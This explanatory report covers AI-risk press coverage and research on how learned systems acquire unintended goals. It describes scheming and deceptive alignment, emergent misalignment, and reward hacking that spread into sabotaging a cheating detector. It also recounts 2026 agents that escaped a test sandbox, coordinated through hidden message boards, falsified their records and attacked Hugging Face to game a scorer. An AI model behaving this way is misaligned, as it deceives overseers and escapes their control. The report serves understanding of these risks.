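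Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of this within ten years above 10 per cent. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and warned that a swarm of more capable agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. By 14 September, Coxon's posts on X had received more than 170 million views, a count that can include repeat views by the same person, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*

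The Associated Press reported on whether AI could "escape human control" and threaten humanity's survival in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). ABC News used the same verb in ABC7 Chicago's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), reporting that OpenAI's models had "escaped" their test environment in the July attack.

The word is fair for the OpenAI incident, because the agents exploited a software flaw to get out of an environment designed to have no internet access. It fits the incidents at Anthropic and Meta badly, because people there had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake. The ABC article makes this distinction and adds that all the companies had removed safeguards on purpose to test the models' limits, but neither point appears in the headline or the first paragraphs.

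Readers who see the probabilities in these reports side by side may also mistake them for rival measurements of the same thing. Hubinger's 10 per cent is for human extinction within a decade, while Amodei's often-quoted 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many disasters that people survive. Both figures are personal judgements and are not calculated from past cases.

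Reporters looked for disagreement. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that extinction gets more media attention than its likelihood deserves. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the same reporter that people are right to feel that something dangerous is happening. She worried that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals.

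### Two dismissals and a warning

President Trump rejected the calls for restraint on 14 September. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public opposition to data centres and for the growing concern about advanced AI, and said that only China was happy about it. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But a president can control AI only if somebody knows how to make it controllable, and the warnings were about that problem.

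In January, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and that these stories scare people away from investing in work that would make AI safer. He could be right about investment in some cases, but the companies issuing the gravest warnings in 2026 had no obvious trouble raising money. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

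Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took the opposite side on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a "tipping point" where AI could begin to do significant harm. He promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, but also said that the outlook was not "all doom". He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that it believed AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported.

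The headline of Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, drops the statement's doubt by presenting what the institute thought possible as something that could happen "soon". It also refers to AI operating without human control, whereas Burnham was talking about systems that *build* their successors without people. A system can do that while people still control what it is allowed to operate.

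Burnham himself blurred the difference between misuse of AI and loss of control over it. He told the committee that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, although the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. If criminals used AI to break into a ministry, that is a good reason to improve security, but it is not evidence that AI is slipping out of human control, because the AI would have been doing what the criminals asked.

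### Measuring human language about machines

Three cases cannot show how common this kind of writing is. Myra Cheng, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure it in *AnthroScore*. They take a sentence about a piece of technology, blank out the technology's name, and have a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

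where the human pronouns are words such as "he" and "she" and the non-human ones are forms of "it". Suppose the sentence is "The bot wanted a private language". If the model gives the human pronouns a total probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.03, the score is ln 20, or about 3. For "Researchers trained the bot on dialogues", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.2, for a score of about −1.4. Anything above zero means that the sentence reads more as if it were about a person.

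Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles about some of those papers. The headlines scored higher than the papers they were based on, which supports the complaint about the press. But the papers' scores also rose steadily over the years and were highest for work on language models, so reporters who write that a machine learned to lie may be copying the researchers' language.

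The score measures wording, not what readers believe. Headlines have little room for more than a subject and an active verb, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the polls ask

The results of polls on AI depend heavily on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. Half were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while 10 per cent were more excited and most of the rest felt both equally. Pew draws its panel from a random sample of addresses, so this is a good measure of general unease, but it does not distinguish people worried about their jobs from people worried about extinction.

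In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults in May 2023, 61 per cent agreed that AI poses a risk to humanity, 22 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure. Agreeing commits respondents to nothing, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. The result also does not show whether those who agreed think the risk is one in two or one in a million.

The poll that comes closest to measuring the fear of losing control is from the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. For a random sample of this size, chance would shift the figures by about two points either way, which is small compared with the effect of the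 wording. The wording favours caution, since few people would choose to build something before anyone has shown that it is safe. The institute also campaigns for such restrictions.

Together, the polls are decent evidence that most Americans want more caution, but weak evidence that most expect machines to take over. All three took place before Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether the coverage of September 2026 changed anyone's mind.

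### Whether the framing misleads

Critics of this coverage also argue that a wrong account of the cause leads people to the wrong remedy. Facebook's bots had not been rewarded for using English, so the researchers needed only to change the training. Shutting the bots down would have made sense if they had been rebelling. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious abilities makes it harder to write good regulation and lets companies shift responsibility onto their systems.

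Purely mechanical language can also mislead people. A language model does predict the next word, but a reader told that it "just" predicts words may conclude that it cannot break into a company. If an agent gets past one obstacle after another to reach a file, "it was trying to get the file" is the shortest accurate description, and it implies no feelings. A description becomes misleading when it adds a motive nobody has observed. Amodei wrote that the agents in the July attack acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". Their coordination is documented, but calling them fanatical is a guess about minds they may not have.

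Some warnings about AI do not rely on the image of a hostile machine. The Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) argues that AI systems can split a goal into tasks, use outside resources and adapt to the results without consciousness or human-like intent. It traces the danger to incomplete goals, weak constraints and unforeseen strategies. Horvitz and West's warning that the window to understand AI is narrowing does not rely on a hostile machine either.

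Headlines do not always reflect the warnings they report. IBTimes UK ran an article titled *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Warns 'Destruction of Humanity' as OpenAI Researcher Resigns*, but the scientist, Jared Kaplan, was mainly concerned about whether to let AI systems train themselves without oversight, a decision he expects people to face between 2027 and 2030. He said the core danger was the loss of that oversight rather than malice.

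### Whether alarm gets results

People who speak plainly about catastrophe argue that nobody acts on careful understatement. Their warnings have had mixed results. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but companies kept training them. In September 2026 the warnings had more effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal pause on advanced development, two other members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to switch their models off, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the next stage of its newest model by six weeks.

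The obvious difference between the two years is that in 2026 there had been an attack. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as a major reason for slowing down, and news of it, rather than any forecast of extinction, led Anthropic and Meta to look for breaches of their own. A detailed account of what had gone wrong gave people something specific to fix. Strong language probably helped spread the story, but the strongest language also gave Trump an easy target.

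### What companies gain

Sceptics say that talk of danger helps AI companies attract investors and recruits, but it may also help them in other ways. The Straits Times reports suspicions that company heads also want to present themselves as the best people to look after AI, or to encourage regulation that suits the largest firms. If a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.1 per cent of it, while a rival with revenue of $40 million would have to close.

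These motives explain general warnings better than they explain admissions of failure like Pachocki's. Amodei's proposals are mixed evidence. He wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, which could embarrass Anthropic. But he also wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead over autocracies, which gives an American company a reason to keep building.

A company can also benefit from wonder at its technology without mentioning danger. Margaret Mitchell thought the Bengali story served Google's public relations, because a program that learns languages by itself sounds far more impressive than one that had read hundreds of books' worth of Bengali. She could correct the story because Google had published each language's share of PaLM's training data. Three researchers, two of them at Google, had to search the data itself to disprove Pichai's claim about parallel sentences.

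## Do learning systems form goals nobody gave them?

Small learning systems can form goals nobody gave them, and researchers have succeeded in making this happen on purpose. It is much harder to tell whether the large models now in use have such goals and, if so, which part of their training is responsible.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to play it. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

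In these levels, a program that heads for the coin and one that heads right and ignores the coin earn the same score if they are equally good at dodging enemies. Training therefore favors neither, and which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Moving right seems to be easier than looking for a coin.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. Like the delivery robot that went to the window, it kept its skill in a new situation but pursued a different aim from the one its developers meant to teach. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

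Langosco and colleagues also measured the difference between a mistaken goal and a lost skill, using a small grid where a program has to move to a goal square. They calculated how probable the program's path would be if it were heading for some square (p₁) and if it were just following a fixed list of moves (p₂). If both explanations start out equally likely, the chance that the program has a goal is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A program that always moved to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, and one that got lost scored about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything much bigger than a grid.

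A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, a program trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. The researchers' baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent, since a coin often lies in the player's path. The small difference may mean only that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the researchers looked at its behaviour, they saw it run straight past coins.

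The program had also learned two substitutes for the coin, one in each of its two parts. One part chose the moves, and the other helped train it by estimating how many points were still to come. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the player went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Someone who had inferred the program's goal from its estimates would have expected the player to stop at the wall.

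In another of their games, the program earned points only by opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now worthless, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

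More varied training often fixes the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results, though it gave the program surprisingly little extra reason to seek the coin. In 1,000 levels, 20 would have a misplaced coin, and a program that ignored coins might pick up 11 of those by accident. It would lose 90 points out of a possible 10,000, or less than 1 per cent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level produced a program that found them anywhere. A maze game needed more variation, and the program kept heading for the corner where the cheese used to be until the researchers had scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

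All these fixes require somebody to think of moving the coin. That is easy in a game with one coin, but a language model's training contains a great many things that usually go together, such as being right and sounding right, and nobody has a list of them.

### Systems that search for ways to reach an objective

The coin program may have learned only to go right. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were worried about more capable systems. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

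Samuel's checkers program was an optimiser, but Samuel wrote both its search procedure and its objective, the piece count. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced both inside a neural network because searching helped with the task. They called this learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, from a Greek word for "below". There would then be two objectives: the one people wrote into the training program and the one the network uses when it searches. Once training ends, only the network's own objective affects what it does.

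The two objectives can differ in the way "get the coin" differs from "go right". Hubinger and colleagues imagined a maze in which every door is red, so that a system trained to reach doors might learn to reach red things. A system that searches for ways to reach a mistaken objective could do more damage than one with a mistaken habit, because it can find new ways to reach that objective in situations its training never covered. Their version of the analogy with evolution compares the system with habits to plants, which have only the habits that evolution selected, and the system that searches to people, who can plan. They did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

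The most troubling case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a system that understands its own training. If a low score will lead to changes in its weights, and so in its objective, the system can protect that objective, whatever it is, by scoring well. The paper calls this deceptive alignment, and later writers call it scheming. Moving the coin would not expose such a system, because it would fetch every coin as long as it believed it was in training.

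The 2019 paper was theoretical, and it described the conditions that lead to learned optimisation as very poorly understood. Langosco and colleagues noted that their games do not demonstrate learned optimisation. The games prove that training can give a system the wrong aim, but they don't establish whether it can also create a planner inside the system.

### Whether bad goals outnumber good ones

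In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out an influential, pessimistic argument about which goal a system will end up with if several fit its training equally well. A system needs a fairly specific goal to honestly do what its developers want, but almost any goal could make it a schemer, because almost any goal gives it a reason to play along during training. There are therefore many more ways to be a schemer than to be honest, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

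Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. Researchers had trained a network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. For each of the other problems, the network could give any of 19,999 answers. Almost every way of filling in those answers is wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have done well on the 992 problems and failed on the rest. In fact, it learned to solve problems it had not seen.

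Bad networks are possible, but ordinary training somehow avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything new. The weights of these networks were quite close to those of networks that work well.

The parody's mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training and 10 of them are good. If all are equally likely, the chance of a bad one is 99 per cent. But if training is 1,000 times more likely to produce each good goal than each bad one, the chance of a bad one is 990 / (10,000 + 990), or about 9 per cent. We can therefore infer very little from the number of goals without knowing how likely training is to produce each one.

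In comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument that counts settings of the weights instead of goals. A simple rule leaves most of the weights free to take any value, so many more settings produce it than produce a complicated one. The corrected argument predicts that a network will learn to add, since addition is simpler than millions of unrelated wrong answers, so the parody no longer applies. But a simple goal isn't necessarily a good one. "Go right" is probably simpler than "get the coin", and anything as intricate as what people want from a powerful AI is probably not among the simplest goals that fit its training.

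One commenter defended Belrose and Pope by noting that placing the coins randomly fixed the coin problem. The program learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Another replied that a system able to scheme would score perfectly in training whatever its goal, so better training levels could not narrow down which goal it learned. He conceded that the coin program was far from able to scheme, and that scheming might not be a good way to think about today's language models.

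Belrose and Pope object more deeply that a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour, not a separate part inside a machine. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching harder would not make this system blackmail the hospital's managers. It would find plans that exploit flaws in its scoring, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. This is a fair warning against reading a grand purpose into any score inside a machine, although a system without such a purpose could still fail its patients.

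The parody refutes the simple counting argument, but it doesn't support Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the chance of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, because rejecting an argument for something is not evidence against it. They also argue that networks favour behaviour that changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour a great deal in response to subtle clues. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, sets out the general form of counting arguments, which includes the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. People disagree about whether training provides such a reason, and they will need experiments to find out.

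### Bad code and bad characters

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw that nobody mentions. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers and users would want. The original model gave no such answers.

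The most informative part is a control experiment in which the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for flawed code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become malicious. The original model had evidently generalized from something the insecure code implied about whoever would write it without a warning, rather than from the code itself.

Others have found the effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage extended to a broad range of questions but affected some far more than others. The model's internal activity on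 a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards, so the training seems to bring out tendencies the model already had.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers searched GPT-4o's internal activity for patterns that could push it towards misaligned answers. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by strengthening single patterns, and returned misaligned models almost to normal by adjusting patterns in the other direction. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched these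 patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and narrow training can make one of the worse ones more prominent. Developers can't always predict a model's behaviour by reading its fine-tuning data, since nobody reading 6,000 pieces of faulty code would expect the model to express a wish to rule the world. But this behaviour falls well short of a learned goal, because a model that gives a villain's answer one time in five and a helpful one otherwise is not reliably pursuing anything. Betley's model also learned from examples that supplied every answer, so this was supervised learning and not self-learning.

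### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking is a different failure from the one in the coin game. When the coin moved, the program's score fell because it was pursuing something other than the reward. A system that hacks its reward scores very well, but the score fails to measure what people wanted. In an example that OpenAI published in 2016, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

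Language models also game their rewards when they write code. If a program grades the code by running tests, a model gets the same reward for solving the problem as for finding another way to make the tests report success. For years this seemed mainly a nuisance, because it only produced bad code.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described several ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to show other kinds of misconduct in tests,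 though its training had not covered them. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary training with human feedback only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled this training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as ever, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. This matches Betley's result with the computer security class. A model that learns to cheat with permission does not also learn to be the sort of character who breaks rules.

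The study is probably the best evidence that rewarding a model for outcomes can produce broad misconduct that nobody asked for. It has clear limits, since the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would earn reward. They were also looking for the problem, which they found and mostly fixed. In normal training, developers would first have to notice the cheating, and that might be harder with a more capable model.

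### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took another approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They looked for values that models might already have, without giving them any special training. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then tested whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model prefers A to B is

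P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If A is worth 1 unit more than B and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time.

A model that answered at random would not rank its options consistently. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and coin tosses would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets formed such a circle. Preferences became more consistent as models became more capable. Some of them were also disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ratio that almost certainly nobody at OpenAI chose. Its choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

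Critics doubt that answers like these reveal values at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers present such questions can change the preferences models appear to have. A forced choice also gives a model no direct way to answer that all lives are worth the same. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and treated a preference for whichever option came first as indifference, which accounts for the effect of order but not for other sources of error.

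Consistent answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model trained on human writing might consistently reproduce the opinions of a certain kind of writer without acting on them. To count as a learned goal, the preference would have to affect what the model does. If an agent in charge of a medical budget kept moving money from American patients to Japanese ones, however its instructions were worded, that would be much stronger evidence than any number of questionnaire answers.

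### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked (their chain of thought). About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

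Each exercise asked an agent to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in that way, so many agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. They began to look for ways to cheat and, in the process, discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

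Within four hours, the agents could cheat on any exercise by working out the right flag without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. As METR understands it, they could have handed in the flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got a flag by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get past it.

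The agents tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, to falsify their own records and to find out how the scoring worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. When it began, 533 agents had been active on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, whereas early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the motive as stealing the answers to the exercises. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason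 for about 60 and the solutions for about 30, though METR warns that the two were often hard to separate. Sixty-six also showed a broader interest in shared computing resources or login details, which broadly fits Bostrom's argument about useful means.

Many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent with doubts reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. But when one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, and the message was never sent.

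Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer. This does not fit the idea of a machine that pursues only its own score. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

People gave the agents the aim of passing the exercise and a rule about how to do it. The agents kept the aim but ignored the rule, and for days they tried one way after another to get a pass. They were seeking the scorer's approval by means their instructions ruled out. That comes close to a learned goal that nobody gave them, and it looks very like reward hacking that continued beyond the test. The transcripts contain little sign of a more ambitious goal. The agents wrote a great deal about fooling the automatic scorer and very little about deceiving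 people.

These findings come with several cautions. The transcripts ran to millions of words, too many for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They found it unreliable and too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and most had impossible tasks.

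The largest gap is how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The outside investigators looked at only a few days in July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The incident is therefore poor evidence of which kind of training made the agents behave this way, though it is good evidence of what they were after.

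### Prediction or reward

People who fear machines that learn without labels usually worry about the stage of training when nobody supplies the answers. In the experiments, the problems seem to have come mostly from other stages. The coin program and Anthropic's cheating model learned from a score, and Betley's model learned from examples with answers. Pretraining on unlabelled text seems to have contributed the villainous characters, but they became prominent only after further training.

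We have good reason to expect prediction to be safer. Suppose a system learns to forecast traffic from last year's records. Its predictions cannot change what the traffic did, so it can improve its score only by being more accurate. If it instead published its forecasts and earned a reward each time one came true, drivers would read them and change their plans, and the system could also improve its score by making forecasts that caused themselves to come true. Training would favour forecasts that managed the traffic in this way, even though nobody had told the system to manage it. A language model in pretraining is like the first system, because the next word of the text is already on the page, while an agent rewarded for results is like the second.

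The line between prediction and reinforcement learning is not sharp. Hubinger and colleagues thought that learned optimisation could in principle arise in any sufficiently flexible learning system, and planning would be of some use to a model that has to predict the next move in a chess game. A model trained only to predict can also write out what a schemer would do next, and if someone connects it to tools, those words become actions. Belrose and Pope argue that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of imitation, in which a system copies its better attempts and avoids its worse ones. That is true of the four answers to a mathematics question, where the right one counted for +0.75. But the system is copying its own attempts, which a person may never have read. For agents that keep learning from their results after release, this applies to everything they do in use (see "Can learning go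 on without people checking it?").

Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that companies should stop racing to build agents and instead build what they call a Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would not act. One part would form theories to explain the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They think it is dangerous to train AI to imitate people or to please them, because people deceive one another and like flattery.

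The system would consider several theories instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose someone asks whether an action will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the risk is 1 per cent. Under a rival theory, which has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is 50 per cent. The system should answer 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or about 6 per cent. If it used only the more likely theory, it would put the risk at just 1 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors propose using such a system to check the actions of other companies' agents and block any whose estimated risk is above a set limit.

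The plan's obvious weakness, which its proponents acknowledge, is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some result and carrying it out. Preventing this would require other safeguards. The commercial problem may be harder, because a company that sold only answers would be competing with companies whose agents did the work customers wanted done. A Scientist AI used as a guard would not have to compete for those customers. But it would have to recognise harmful actions that an agent had disguised, and the agents in July had already learned to falsify parts of their own records.

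## Can learning go on without people checking it?

Developers run the training of most machine-learning systems in use and then freeze the weights, so customers get the version that the developers tested. People who call machine learning "uncontrolled" sometimes mean that nobody is in charge of it, which is wrong for these systems.

The word "uncontrolled" fits better when a system keeps changing after testing. Suppose developers test an agent on Monday, and by Friday it has saved 40 notes about its work, written two small programs and changed the order in which it does things. Monday's test covered none of these changes. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, and nobody repaired the damage, the chance that at least one of 100 changes had broken something would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a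 small risk adds up when changes are frequent. Whether such learning is uncontrolled depends on whether anybody examines the changes before they take effect and can undo them afterwards.

### How an agent changes itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-evolving agents, which change themselves on the basis of experience. They divide such an agent into its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the steps it follows and their order. An agent can retrain its model on problems it has made up, save notes on what worked, write a program and keep it for later, or start making three drafts of everything and picking the best. They write the process as

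θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the state of all four parts when the agent begins task i, and τᵢ is the record of what it did during the task. The feedback, rᵢ, can come from a customer, a computer check or the agent's own review. People write f, the procedure that turns θᵢ, τᵢ and rᵢ into the next version of the agent.

Suppose a shop's customer service agent has no notes about refunds. A customer demands a refund he is not owed, the agent pays it, and he gives the agent five stars. The procedure f adds a note that refunds lead to high ratings. The next customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, but the agent offers her a refund as well. She is delighted, so the note seems even better supported.

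Developers test θ₀ before release. After 1,000 tasks, customers are using θ₁₀₀₀, which depends on every previous task and rating, and the rule doesn't require a person to look at any version in between. Designers usually choose f to get the highest total score over many tasks, and that score usually measures performance, with safety included only if somebody has added it.

### What experience did to safeguards

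Shao and colleagues got their most striking result with a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed the same. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs, with and without the summaries in its prompt. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the summaries and 54.4 per cent with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and in the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries it neither refused nor succeeded.

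Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on its past experience. When they told it to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions, refusals rose to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The main comparison was between prompts with and without the strategies, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of adding a lot of text about coding.

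Another experiment had a cleaner control. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, followed by a new request for which that shortcut was wrong. None of the seven models they tested gave an unsafe answer to the requests alone, but with the history added, the models gave unsafe answers about 72 per cent of the time on average. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, the experiment does not measure how often a working agent would acquire one.

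To see how it might happen, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, much like the shop's agent above. Ten questions are a coarse measure, but the timing shows a risk of checking an agent only at long intervals. An operator who tested this agent at rounds 50 and 100 would have found nothing wrong at round 50, and the agent could then have served about 40 customers badly before the next test.

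Safety declined more gradually when models changed their weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, which uses no outside data, a model sets itself programming problems and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. All the models that Shao and colleagues examined were less safe after this training, and when they repeated it for 200 steps and tested every tenth version, safety fell steadily. It fell even when the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training. Another agent, which learned to use a computer by practising tasks built around its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

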